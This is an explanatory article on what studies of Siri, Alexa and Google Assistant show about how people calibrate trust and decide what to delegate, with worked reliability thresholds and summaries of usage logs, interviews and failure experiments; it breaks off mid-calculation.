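# What a Decade of Consumer Voice Assistants Teaches About Trust in AI Agents

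## What are voice assistants and agents, and when is trust in them calibrated?

A voice assistant is a consumer program that answers or acts on spoken commands. The best known are Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, which run on phones and on smart speakers (loudspeakers with built-in microphones). From 2011 on, hundreds of millions of people learned to use them, and researchers recorded which tasks people delegated, which they kept for themselves and how they reacted to the assistants' mistakes.

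Companies now also sell AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions with the tools and accounts a person has given them. Letting an agent answer email or move money is riskier than asking a speaker to set a timer. How well people's experience with voice assistants predicts their experience with agents depends partly on how the systems work and partly on what we mean by trusting them.

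### One command, step by step

Suppose that someone in 2018 says "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes" to a speaker on the kitchen counter. The command passes through a chain of separate programs, which Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, a philosopher and an engineer, outline in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*

A request to Alexa starts with a wake-word detector, a small model that runs on the speaker and scores how closely incoming sound resembles "Alexa". The speaker begins to record and sends the audio to Amazon's servers only once the score passes a set level. A voice on the television can also raise the score past that level, causing a false activation, in which the assistant starts to listen or act though nobody addressed it.

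On the server, a speech-recognition model turns the sound into text. Noise from a running tap may cause it to transcribe "ten" as "two". A language-understanding program then compares the text with a list of intents, which are actions that developers have defined in advance, each with blanks to fill. "Set a timer" is one intent, and its blank is a duration, here ten minutes. If the person had said only "set a timer", the blank would have stayed empty and the assistant would have replied, "For how long?" If the words had matched no intent, it would have replied with an apology or a web search. Once the blank is filled, the software starts the countdown, and a speech-synthesis model reads out a stock sentence such as "Ten minutes, starting now."

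Developers had written every action that such an assistant could take, so a misheard word could trigger the wrong action but never one they hadn't written. The person usually noticed the mistake at once because the reply repeated the duration. But the reply gave no sign of doubt. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis point out that assistants typically speak in flat assertions, and that users have few ways to learn how confident the underlying models were. Each model in the chain can also fail on its own, so they want engineers to test the parts separately and in realistic noise.

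### From Siri to agents

Apple (2011) announced Siri on 4 October 2011 and released it in beta ten days later with the iPhone 4S. Siri could place calls, send messages, schedule meetings and search the web. It used personal data from the start. For example, the request "Remind me to call Mom when I get home" needs both the address book and the phone's location. Amazon released Alexa with its Echo speaker in 2014, according to Fadilpasic (2026) in *Siri Or Alexa*, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. The original Alexa ran on more than 600 million devices by the time Amazon began replacing it, according to *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*.

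By then all three assistants had been surpassed by large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that can handle requests no developer anticipated. Amazon (2025) announced a rebuilt Alexa+ in February 2025, with a new architecture that it said connects language models to tens of thousands of services and devices. US members of Amazon Prime have had it at no extra cost since February 2026, according to Amazon (2026). Google let Android users replace its assistant with Gemini, its own language model, though at first the phone still used the old assistant for some tasks. In June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI, "rebuilt from the ground up" (Apple, 2026), and released it on 14 September. Google's Gemini models helped to train it, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Most studies of voice assistants concern the products as they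 were before these changes, so they don't describe what Siri or Alexa does now.

By the time the new Siri arrived, Apple's rivals had already moved on to agents that write code, search through files and use apps, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026). Given a request such as "find an evening next week when the four of us are free, and book a table", an agent has to choose the steps itself, because no developer has written them down. It has to read the owner's calendar, email three friends, wait, compare the replies, search for restaurants, fill in a booking form and perhaps enter a card number. The result of each step determines the next. If the agent misreads one friend's reply, the mistake affects every later step, and the owner may notice nothing until a confirmation arrives for the wrong night.

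Someone who asks a voice assistant to set a kitchen timer only has to wonder whether it recognized the words, while someone using an agent also has to wonder whether it chose sensible actions. Voice assistants and agents now overlap, since Alexa+ can make reservations and Siri AI can act across several apps.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Engineers and psychologists were studying trust in machines long before Siri, mostly in cockpits and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, drew that work together. They define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that someone or something acting for them will help them reach a goal, in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, namely acting on a system's output or letting it act. (Lee and See use the word "agent" for any person or machine that acts on somebody's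 behalf, which is much wider than "AI agent".)

How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they use it. A factory operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A driver may have little trust in Siri but dictate a message to it anyway because typing at the wheel is worse. So a survey that asks people whether they trust Alexa measures their attitude, while a log of what they ask Alexa to do measures their behaviour.

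Lee and See graph a machine's real capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust in it on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated when it falls on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust below the diagonal is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. Their example is the operators who rejected automated controllers in paper mills and so lost benefits the controllers could have brought.

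In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley had already named the behaviour that goes with each error. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and they found that false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. If a real fault turns up once in 1,000 checks, the detector will give about one true alarm and ten false ones over those checks, and operators will learn to ignore the alarms. The same arithmetic applies to a wake-word detector, since people talk near a smart speaker far more than they talk to it.

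Parasuraman and Riley also described the abuse of automation, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how people will then perform. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so users whose trust is badly calibrated aren't necessarily careless.

People with a trusting temperament do not necessarily overtrust machines. Lee and See discuss a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

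### One voice, many functions

Lee and See argue that trust should be specific as well as right on average. It should have functional specificity, which means that it differs between the parts of a system as their reliability differs. A user with this kind of trust would rely on a speaker's timers but doubt its medical answers, even though both come in the same voice. Trust should also have temporal specificity, which means that it changes as the system's capability changes. A speaker that works well in a quiet kitchen deserves less trust during a noisy party. A software update can matter even more. When a company replaces the software behind a familiar name, ten years of experience with that name become weak evidence about the new system, whether the change made it better or worse.

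People seem only partly able to do this. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted its outputs so that its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but about half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, prescribes. Those estimates affected whether participants accepted the AI's output more than their confidence in their own ability did.

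Some carry-over is defensible, since a person who knows nothing about how well an AI plans travel might reasonably take how well it corrects grammar as a hint. The slow revision is harder to justify. However, the participants judged single outputs, and accepting a corrected sentence is very different from letting an agent manage an inbox unsupervised.

Stamatiou and Karakonstantis would not use the word trust for voice assistants. In the philosophical accounts they draw on, a person who trusts accepts the risk of betrayal and expects the other party to honour a commitment. Someone can reasonably feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only annoyed when a shelf collapses. A voice assistant carries out instructions and cannot take on an obligation, so they conclude that people can rely on it but have no grounds for trusting it.

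Stamatiou and Karakonstantis open with the case of an American couple who sued Google after Google Maps took them through a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. A navigation app offers routes and doesn't claim to protect anyone from hijackers, but the couple evidently expected something broader. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis attribute such expectations to how companies build these products. One voice does so many jobs that users can hardly say what they are relying on it for. Companies also design it for social exchange, and it sounds equally confident about everything it says.

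Much of this dispute is about what "trust" means. Trust in Lee and See's sense requires only an expectation and something at stake, and people plainly have expectations of machines that make no promises. The companies behind the machines can make promises, but Stamatiou and Karakonstantis set trust in organisations aside because it is ultimately trust in people. Their explanation of why expectations spread is useful whatever the attitude is called, because a user who can't say what the assistant is for can't hold a separate opinion of each function.

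A product's design can lower trust as well as inflate it. Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022) argue in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration* that conversational agents should sometimes lower users' trust on purpose. They are concerned about purchases, bookings and financial advice, where familiarity with a voice can make users less critical. They cite a study in which simple social cues, such as a human-sounding name, made people more likely to share banking details.

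Dubiel and colleagues would let users turn unprompted recommendations on and off, and have the assistant suggest alternatives to someone who orders fast food for the fourth time in a week. They also want the assistant to disclose default choices. In one of their invented dialogues, an ordinary assistant books a cinema seat for $25. The redesigned assistant mentions that the website reserves luxury seats by default, the user tells it to always pick the cheapest, and it finds a seat for $18. To help users check results, an assistant could show a list of flights on a nearby screen, or hesitate audibly when it lacks access to every airline's prices. They based these proposals on earlier literature and did not test them with users, and they concede that people may find a questioning assistant confrontational.

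### When is it worth delegating?

Delegation means handing a task or decision to a system instead of doing it oneself. Biswas and colleagues distinguish this from consultation, where a person asks for suggestions but keeps the final say. How reliable a system must be before delegation makes sense depends on how bad a mistake would be, and the exact threshold can be calculated with simple algebra.

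Let p be the chance that the system does the task correctly, B the value of a correct result, and C the cost of a wrong one. Count leaving the task undone as zero. On average, delegating brings in pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it pays when

pB − (1 − p)C > 0.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C).

When someone asks for a song, the right song is worth 1 unit and the wrong one causes 1 unit of irritation before the listener stops it, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. An assistant that gets songs right slightly more often than not is worth asking. When someone asks to send money, a correct transfer saves about a minute, also worth 1 unit, but a transfer to the wrong account does 99 units of harm, so the threshold is 99/(1 + 99) = 0.99. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that two commands that each take five seconds to say can require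 very different levels of reliability.

A false belief about an assistant's reliability does harm only when the believed and actual figures fall on opposite sides of the same threshold. Suppose that the assistant gets either command right 95% of the time and its owner believes the figure is 99.5%. The owner delegates both tasks. This is the right choice for songs, where it gains an average of 0.90 units per request, but for transfers it loses an average of 4 units per request (0.95 − 0.05 × 99). An owner who believed the figure was 40% would delegate neither task, which is right for transfers but gives up the average gain of 0.90 units on each song.

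In most cases the alternative to delegating is doing the job by hand. If that is worth M, net of effort, the condition becomes p > (C + M)/(B + C). For someone who could play the song from their phone at a net value of 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. For a cook with dough on both hands, M is close to zero, so using the speaker is clearly better. People can also get this comparison wrong. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces some misuse and disuse to people who misjudge the value of the automated and manual options, or who overlook that they have both.

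High thresholds are also hard to check from experience. After 50 correct results in a row, a user still can't rule out with 95% confidence a failure rate of nearly 6%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 in a row, and they have to be money transfers or equally difficult tasks, because successful timers are poor evidence about transfers.

All this limits what an observer can conclude from a refusal. Someone who asks Alexa for music every day but never gives it access to a bank account may undertrust it with money, or may know how often it goes wrong and recognize that a banking mistake would be expensive.

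## What did people hand over to voice assistants, and what did they keep?

Mostly they handed over music, quick questions and light switches. The largest body of evidence comes from Ammari and colleagues (2019), in *Music, Search, and IoT*, who obtained the command histories of 170 people with Alexa or Google Home speakers. Both companies keep a log that the owner can open, and the owners passed on copies after taking out personal information. The researchers could therefore count what people had actually asked for, without relying on their memories. They also interviewed 19 users. Mozilla, whose researchers took part in the study, published these figures:

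| | Alexa | Google Home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 82 | 88 |
| Commands | 193,665 | 65,499 |
| Period | May 2015 to August 2017 | September 2016 to July 2017 |
| Average length of a user's log | 210 days | 110 days |
| Average commands per day of use | 18.2 | 23.2 |
| Most common category | Music | Search |
| Commands to home devices | about 17% | about 10% |
| Misheard or not understood | 11% | 17% |

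The two companies log errors differently, so the last row doesn't show that Alexa was more accurate. The Google Home average of 23.2 commands a day is well above the median of 10 because some very busy days pull it up.

People used voice search for small tasks, such as converting units while cooking, looking up trivia with friends or asking who sang a song. Most commands to home devices turned lights on or off. If any of this went wrong, the person lost a few seconds.

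These logs give an incomplete picture of what people were willing to delegate, though. They count commands regardless of importance, so thirty song requests count for more than one important phone call. The owners may have deleted some of their more sensitive requests along with the personal information. The logs also don't include tasks that people refused to delegate.

### Habits formed early

Bentley and colleagues (2018) studied how use changed over time. They also analyzed 65,499 commands from 88 Google Home households, evidently the same logs, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. People made certain kinds of request at certain times of day. In some areas their commands grew longer as they tried new ways of using the speaker, but they rarely explored new topics. *Investigating the Day-to-Day Experiences of Users with Traumatic Brain Injury* (2023) reviews several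 such home studies. In one, by Beneteau and colleagues, families used and explored their Echo Dot less over time, and they often learned of new uses from friends and relatives instead of the Alexa app.

Amazon seems to have seen the same thing. *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021) reported from internal documents that in some years, 15% to 25% of new owners had stopped using Alexa by the second week. According to Tom's Guide's *People quickly grow tired of Alexa, report claims*, Amazon staff observed in a 2019 document that within three hours, new users find half of the features they will ever use. Amazon responded that the documents were outdated or inaccurate.

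People can keep using a voice assistant even if they use it for only a few things. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed one Italian adult with Down syndrome for nine months. Apart from a month when the speaker was switched off, this person had roughly 600 to 850 exchanges with Alexa a month, with no decline. Music was again the largest category, but the speaker also gave reminders to take medication and to put on glasses before going out.

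### Fourteen regular users

Researchers had to ask people what they kept for themselves. In *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now (the forerunner of Google Assistant) and one used Microsoft's Cortana; two of them used both Siri and Google Now. Most talked to their assistant daily, but eleven regarded it as an entertaining extra, and only two called themselves serious users.

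All but one user had started by playing with the assistant, for instance by asking for jokes. Luger and Sellen suspect that the scripted jokes did some harm. A witty reply made the assistant seem to understand conversation, so people expected it to handle practical requests just as well. One user said Siri "nailed the jokes" but had trouble with the rest.

Users made up their minds about an assistant after it repeatedly failed at a task that mattered to them. Most said this took between two and six failures. Sarah, a magazine editor, gave Siri the benefit of the doubt at first and then decided, "no, you're always going to be rubbish". Another user, Allan, tried several times to get Siri to book cinema tickets and then stopped asking. After such failures, people often kept using the assistant only for basic jobs. Checking the weather was the most common request, followed by reminders.

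Participants refused to delegate phone calls more often than any other task. Viv, a researcher, said she would never risk it because she would end up calling somebody she didn't want to. Allan imagined his phone ringing a contact he hadn't spoken to for seven or eight years. One participant with family in the United States thought Americans would mind less, since a wrong number there could turn into a friendly chat. If so, two people with equally good assistants and equally accurate beliefs about them could still differ over whether to let the assistant dial.

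All 14 users wanted to see on a screen that a complex task had gone right. For ordinary alarms, they came to accept a spoken confirmation once it had worked repeatedly, but not for important ones. The two serious users delegated most of the work but kept control of the last step, where a mistake would reach someone else. They read dictated messages before sending them and let the assistant call only people they knew well.

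That check was hard to do because people mainly used assistants when their hands or eyes were busy. Adam, a lecturer who cycled to work, liked to have incoming messages read to him, but he wouldn't dictate a reply while cycling because he couldn't see how Siri had transcribed his words.

Technical knowledge made a large difference. People who knew little about the technology began with higher expectations, and when a request failed they tended to blame themselves and reported feeling stupid or slow. They were also more likely to conclude that the assistant couldn't learn, so they tried fewer new things. Those who knew more expected less, blamed the software and kept rephrasing until it worked. Half of all participants said they didn't know what their assistant could do. People who don't use a feature because they've never heard of it aren't showing distrust.

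The serious users put in the most effort. Graham, a consultant, first taught Siri who his parents were, so that it could remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. Luger and Sellen found that satisfaction rose with this effort. Causation could run either way, since people whose assistant understands them have more reason to make the effort. Four of the five women said their assistant couldn't reliably recognize their voice, while the men had this problem less consistently.

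This was a small, mostly male and mostly British group, and the "two to six" figure comes from participants' memories rather than logs, but later work found the same general pattern. Digital News Report's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News* combined in-home research, focus groups and surveys in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found mostly basic use and much frustration with complex tasks. Long and Chilton (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers*, interviewed 15 owners and traced non-use mainly to slow interaction, poor handling of complex tasks, features that people couldn't find, and the mistaken belief that the speaker was a truly intelligent assistant. They also defend simple uses, such as setting a timer with wet hands, as useful even if owners find them trivial.

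### People who had tried Siri and drifted away

Regular users are the people for whom an assistant worked well enough. In *What can I help you with?*, Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017) cite a survey in which 98% of iPhone users had tried Siri but only 30% used it regularly. They recruited 20 people from a university community, most of whom rarely used Siri or had stopped using it. Each participant attempted six tasks with Siri, such as sending a text and finding a recipe, and joined one of five focus groups the next day.

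Some people were impressed by Siri, but they often needed several tries. Siri gave forecasts for the wrong period or prepared messages to the wrong contact. In the focus groups, several people said they didn't trust it even with alarms and calls. One said that Siri had called the wrong person many times, and that they would probably check any alarm it set, which "defeats the entire purpose of its existence".

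Participants also avoided voice assistants for reasons that had little to do with reliability. They felt foolish talking to a phone on a bus. Siri made them unlock the screen or tap the right "John", so it wasn't really hands-free, and it opened Apple Maps for people who preferred Google's. Many were sure Apple kept everything they said, and several had switched features off for that reason.

Participants surprised Cowan and colleagues by ranking health and banking details as less sensitive than personal relationships and work. One would not let Siri send a signed contract or a birth announcement without checking it first. Whether a task involves money is therefore a poor guide to whether people consider it high-stakes. Once a colleague has read a message meant for someone else, the mistake can't be reversed the way some bank transfers can.

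### Seven older adults and their reminders

For *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use* (2020), Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater put Echo Dots in the homes of seven people aged 65 or over who used a computer or phone less than once a day. For three weeks they collected logs and daily diary entries by phone, and interviewed the participants weekly. After they removed stray wake words, "stop" commands and unintelligible entries, 1,049 commands remained.

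Average use fell from about 60 commands per person in the first week to 40 in the third week. Music dropped from 23.9% of commands to 2.9%, apparently because the novelty wore off, while grocery lists rose from 2.9% to 8.2%. Requests for information stayed at about a third of commands.

Everyone had expected reminders to be useful, and three participants had some trouble with their memory. But only 26 commands (2.5%) were for reminders, 18 of them in the first week. Five of the seven didn't find reminders or alarms reliable. One man said that before a job interview he would set an alarm on Alexa, but would also set "all kinds of alarms" elsewhere and have friends and family call him. He was reluctant to put his life "in the hands of a machine" by relying on it for medication.

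But a speaker with perfect hearing would have resolved only some of the participants' doubts. Some worried that the power or the internet would fail, or that they'd be out of earshot when the reminder sounded. Others feared that they would forget to set it. One woman asked Alexa to tell her when it was six o'clock, and the speaker didn't treat this as a reminder because she hadn't used the word "remind".

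The same people were much less guarded when they wanted information. Health was the largest topic, at 16% of their 366 questions, and six of the seven people asked at least one health question. They asked about prednisone, diabetes and blood pressure. One woman wanted to verify Alexa's answers on her computer but never did, because the computer was too slow and needed repair. Yet she refused to use the speaker for shopping or other financial transactions.

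I suspect these users were more cautious about tasks where they could see the assistant fail. Someone who misses an appointment finds out that the reminder failed, but a wrong answer about a drug sounds like a right one. Health answers may have deserved more trust than alarms did, but users had little way of knowing.

### Buying things by voice

Shopping is the one case where people could have delegated spending on a large scale, and the published numbers for it vary widely. In August 2018 the news site The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far that year. According to Gizmodo, the figures came from two people briefed on Amazon's internal numbers, who also said Amazon had sold about 50 million devices. About 90% of those who tried voice shopping didn't try again, according to Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything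 with their voice*. Amazon told Quartz that it disagreed with the numbers but offered no others.

eMarketer's *Voice Commerce’s Growing Pains* estimated that the United States alone would have 17.2 million voice buyers by the end of 2018, or 28.2% of smart speaker users. Two per cent of 50 million devices would be about one million. Part of the gap may come from what each source counted. The Information's figure covers part of one year and only Alexa, while some surveys may have asked whether people had ever bought anything by voice. Nobody outside Amazon can say which figure is closer for Alexa.

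According to eMarketer, much of the buying on Echo speakers was reorders of items such as shampoo or paper towels. A shopper who reorders has already chosen the brand and roughly knows the price, so the assistant has little left to get wrong.

When a shopper asks for a product they haven't bought before, the assistant has to choose one. *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (2022) describes an audit of 1,000 shopping queries in which Alexa picked a single product and put it in the customer's cart. It described the product as "Amazon's Choice" for 662 queries and as "a top result" for another 251. On a website, the shopper could have compared several products at a glance. People may have avoided buying by voice because they distrusted Alexa's choice or because they wanted to see the products, and sales figures can't show which.

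### Did people trust the assistants too little?

People may have used voice assistants mostly to play music and set timers because they had noticed that the assistants were weak. Another possible explanation is undertrust, meaning that the assistants were capable of more than people trusted them to do.

There is good evidence that they were weak. Some comes from the errors in Ammari's logs, and some from *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and Huang, 2024), which recorded Alexa in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks. The recorder ran for ten seconds after each exchange, so it also captured people's reactions. Alexa often misunderstood what people wanted, and attempts to correct it typically led to further errors. These systems have more trouble with older adults' speech, so the result may not hold for everyone, but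 it suggests that users couldn't count on correcting a mistake by talking.

What people refused to delegate also fits the second reading. The more serious a mistake would be, the more reliable an assistant has to be before people delegate to it, so one that is good enough to play songs may not be good enough to make phone calls. Luger and Sellen's participants even distinguished between ordinary and important alarms, and between calls to close friends and calls to others, which they wouldn't have done if they simply distrusted machines in general.

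But the way people judged assistants could mislead them. A user who gives up on a task at the second failure has a 62% chance of giving up within the first ten attempts if the assistant succeeds 80% of the time. Even if it succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of giving up within 30 attempts is about 45%. Abandoning an assistant that is 95% reliable makes sense for risky calls but is a mistake for shopping lists, where an error does little harm. Luger and Sellen report how many failures people put up with but not how many attempts they made, and two failures in three attempts suggest a much less reliable assistant than two in fifty.

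People who give up on an assistant because they underestimate it also lose the chance to discover their mistake, whereas people who overestimate it keep using it and can find out they were wrong, at least when its failures are visible. This matters because the software changed. Most of Cowan and colleagues' participants said that Siri's speech recognition had improved a great deal since its first release, but a person who had given up on Siri in 2012 had little chance to notice.

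The evidence suggests that people trusted the assistants about as much as they should have with calls, messages and important alarms. Undertrust is more plausible for low-risk features that people dropped after a few early failures and never tried again. Much of the remaining non-use had other causes: people didn't know what the assistant could do, felt embarrassed or worried about privacy.

To settle the matter, researchers would need three numbers for the same person and task: how often the assistant succeeds with that person's voice, how often the person thinks it succeeds, and what success rate would make delegating worthwhile. An average across users would not be enough, because recognition varied so much between speakers. Recordings like those of Mahmood and colleagues could supply the first number for tasks that people already delegate. For tasks they refuse to delegate, researchers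 would have to stage trials, such as having participants ask for calls to a test phone. If a participant thinks Siri succeeds with 60% of calls, but the trials show 97%, the refusal is undertrust if the participant would need only 90%. If the participant would need 99%, the refusal is sound even though the 60% estimate is wrong.

Researchers could also test the causes with an experiment that shows one group of refusers their own measured success rates and gives another group a few seconds to cancel each call before it connects. If the first group starts to delegate calls, mistaken beliefs were holding them back. If only the second group does, the obstacle was the consequences of a wrong call.

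## How did people react when an assistant got something wrong?

People usually stopped giving the assistant that task for a while but kept using it for others. How much confidence they lost depended on the kind of mistake. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues collected examples of failures, interviewed 12 users and surveyed 268 more. Baughan was an intern at Google at the time, and the other researchers all worked there. Google makes one of the assistants involved.

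### Twelve kinds of failure

The researchers first asked people who used a voice assistant at least weekly to describe times when it had failed. Each person answered questions about three kinds of failure, picked at random from a list of twelve. They reported what they had said, how the assistant had responded and what was going on around them. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 199 failures from 107 people.

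Baughan and colleagues sorted the failures by the stage at which the assistant seemed to go wrong. It could fail to detect whether someone was addressing it (attention), capture the words (perception), work out what the person wanted (understanding), or give the right answer or action (response). The sorting took some guesswork because nobody could see inside the assistant. Two raters who classified a sample independently agreed on 70% of cases in their last round.

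Three examples show how much these failures varied. Someone watching a fight on television asked how old Johnny Walker was, meaning the fighter, and the assistant said the whisky company Johnny Walker was founded in 1865. This was an ambiguity failure. Another person asked when a Taco Bell closed, was told "1am", and drove there to find that it had closed at 11:30pm. This was an incorrect action, a label that also covers wrong information. A third asked the assistant to turn off the lights, but it kept listening for so long that the person got up and did it. Baughan and colleagues call this overcapture.

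For the survey, 268 other users each read twelve such stories, one of each kind, and imagined that an assistant they knew had made the mistake. After each story they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in three statements. One was about ability: that the assistant is "generally capable of accurately responding to commands". Another was about benevolence, meaning that its makers designed it to satisfy its users' commands. The last was about integrity, which here meant that it would not harm its users. The average ratings for ability and benevolence were as follows:

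| Failure | Stage | What the assistant did | Ability | Benevolence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | Understanding | Chose a reasonable meaning, but not the intended one | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| False activation | Attention | Started when nobody had addressed it | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Delayed trigger | Attention | Responded too late to be useful | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Noisy channel | Perception | Lost the request in background noise | 49.2 | 57.9 |
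| Truncation | Perception | Stopped listening too early | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| No understanding | Understanding | Matched the request to no action | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Incorrect action | Response | Understood, but gave a wrong answer | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| No action | Response | Heard the request and then did nothing | 43.2 | 50.7 |
| Misunderstanding | Understanding | Did something other than what the person wanted | 42.4 | 52.9 |
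| Transcription | Perception | Mistook a word for a similar one | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Missed trigger | Attention | Ignored its wake word | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Overcapture | Perception | Went on listening too long | 38.5 | 47.0 |

The stage at which an assistant failed didn't predict the damage well. Ambiguity and misunderstanding belong to the same stage but lie 20 points apart. Baughan and colleagues think it mattered more whether people could see why the assistant had gone wrong. Users tended to blame themselves for an ambiguous request. They also forgave false activations, which hadn't stopped them from doing anything. One interviewee found these "irritating but funny".

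### Wasted time and wrong answers

People rated an assistant's ability lower after it had listened too long (38.5) than after it had given a wrong answer (44.0). In a statistical model that allowed for how trusting each person was in general, ability ratings were still about 12% lower after the assistant had listened too long (a coefficient of −0.13 on a logarithmic scale). Benevolence ratings were also lower (−0.193 on the same scale).

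Baughan and colleagues attribute this to wasted time, and an interviewee whose assistant kept listening also spoke of wasted time. That can't be the whole explanation, because an assistant that responds too late to be useful also wastes time, yet participants rated its ability 49.3, better than after a wrong answer. The researchers didn't ask participants how much time they thought they had lost, and they used only five stories for each kind of failure, so the details of a few stories could have shifted the averages.

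The ranking makes some sense if people were judging accuracy. A human listener might also have thought of the whisky, so the Johnny Walker mistake is weak evidence that the assistant is inaccurate. A false activation is evidence about the wake-word detector, but not much about how well the assistant answers questions.

The ranking is less helpful as a guide to what to delegate. The person with the lights knew at once that the command had failed and lost a few seconds, while the person who wanted Taco Bell had no warning and made a wasted trip. Wrong answers do more harm, so they should make people more careful than slow ones do. Participants did seem to notice the danger when the researchers asked about it directly. Their belief that the assistant wouldn't cause harm fell furthest after incorrect actions, to 53.6, compared with 61.8 after a missed trigger.

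These numbers don't measure how much trust a failure destroyed, because nobody rated the assistant beforehand. A rating of 44 might be a large drop from 90 or a small one from 50. If an assistant has handled 95 of 100 requests correctly and then fails once more, its success rate falls from 95% to 94.1%, so a user who based their trust on that record would hardly change their mind. A rating in the forties would be a huge overreaction for that user, but participants may not have read the scale as a success rate.

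The participants were also reacting to stories, and all of them used voice assistants fairly regularly, so they may have been more forgiving than other people. The interviews relied on memory, and none of the 12 interviewees mentioned a missed trigger, although the survey ranked it among the most damaging failures. Either missed triggers are rarer than the survey suggests, or people resent them at the time and soon forget them.

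### Pausing a task and coming back to it

After each story, participants also rated how far they would trust the assistant with three tasks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 3.29 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a coworker and 1.56 for transferring money. People who rated the assistant's ability higher trusted it more with each task. These trust ratings also have no baseline from before the stories. Most people were probably already unwilling to send money by voice, so the low score for transfers is little evidence of the effect of mistakes.

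Baughan and colleagues found that after many kinds of failure, people stopped using the assistant for that task, kept using it for things they considered simple, such as music, and later tried the task with it again. One interview participant, whose assistant sometimes pulled up the wrong contact, dialled by hand "the next couple times", but would later let the assistant try again when walking to the car with keys in one hand. Another had trouble buying a particular sweater through the assistant and went back to searching for difficult items themselves, but still asked it to look for groceries.

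Luger and Sellen's users had been less patient a few years earlier and often gave up on complex tasks for good. Better software may explain part of the difference, since many of Baughan's interviewees thought their assistant was usually accurate. But some people still permanently stopped using an assistant for a particular task after it failed. One person had never got an assistant to play a song in Spanish or French, and concluded that it had "no ability to understand me in a different language".

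Giving up phone calls for a while limits the damage if the assistant really is bad at them, but playing songs in the meantime reveals little about whether it has improved. The participant with the car keys seems to have gone back to calls because their hands were full, not because calls had become more reliable. When the assistant didn't recognize the band 100 gecs, another interviewee spelled out "G-E-C-S", which worked. They kept using it for music but remained wary of artists whose names they thought it would have trouble understanding. This is close to what Lee and See mean by functional specificity, because the person lowered their trust only where the assistant had shown a weakness.

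### When the assistant corrects itself

An assistant that noticed its own mistakes could spare people some of this effort. In *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction* (2021), Cuadra, Li and colleagues tested this idea with 101 university students. The students imagined they were about to drive to a friend's house, and each asked an Amazon Echo Dot to give directions, message the friend, set a reminder and play relaxing music.

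The researchers had programmed Alexa's responses. Alexa made mistakes with some students, such as playing heavy metal, and offered some students a correction: "You don't seem pleased. Did I get that wrong?" Combining these two conditions gave four groups, including one in which Alexa offered corrections although it had made no mistakes. No software was detecting errors, so the students had to imagine that Alexa could see their reactions through a camera.

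Afterwards the students rated how successful, efficient and frustrated Alexa had made them feel. Cuadra and colleagues combined these answers into one score and compared the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ:

| Comparison | Difference in feeling successful |
| --- | --- |
| Mistakes without correction, against no mistakes | 3.7 lower |
| Mistakes with correction, against mistakes without | 2.3 higher |
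| Mistakes with correction, against no mistakes | 1.4 lower |
| Needless correction, against no mistakes and no correction | 0.9 lower |

Correction made up for much of the damage but not all of it. Students preferred a perfect Alexa to one that erred and recovered. The researchers had expected the opposite, partly because people in several earlier experiments had liked faulty robots best. The students also found Alexa anxious when it offered unneeded corrections, rating it 1.6 standard deviations less calm than the Alexa that got everything right and offered no corrections.

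Cuadra and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how sure an assistant should be of a mistake before it tries to repair one. Their results allow a rough estimate. Let q be the chance that the assistant has just made a mistake. Asking gains about 2.3 units if it has and costs about 0.9 if it hasn't, so asking pays on average when

2.3q > 0.9(1 − q),

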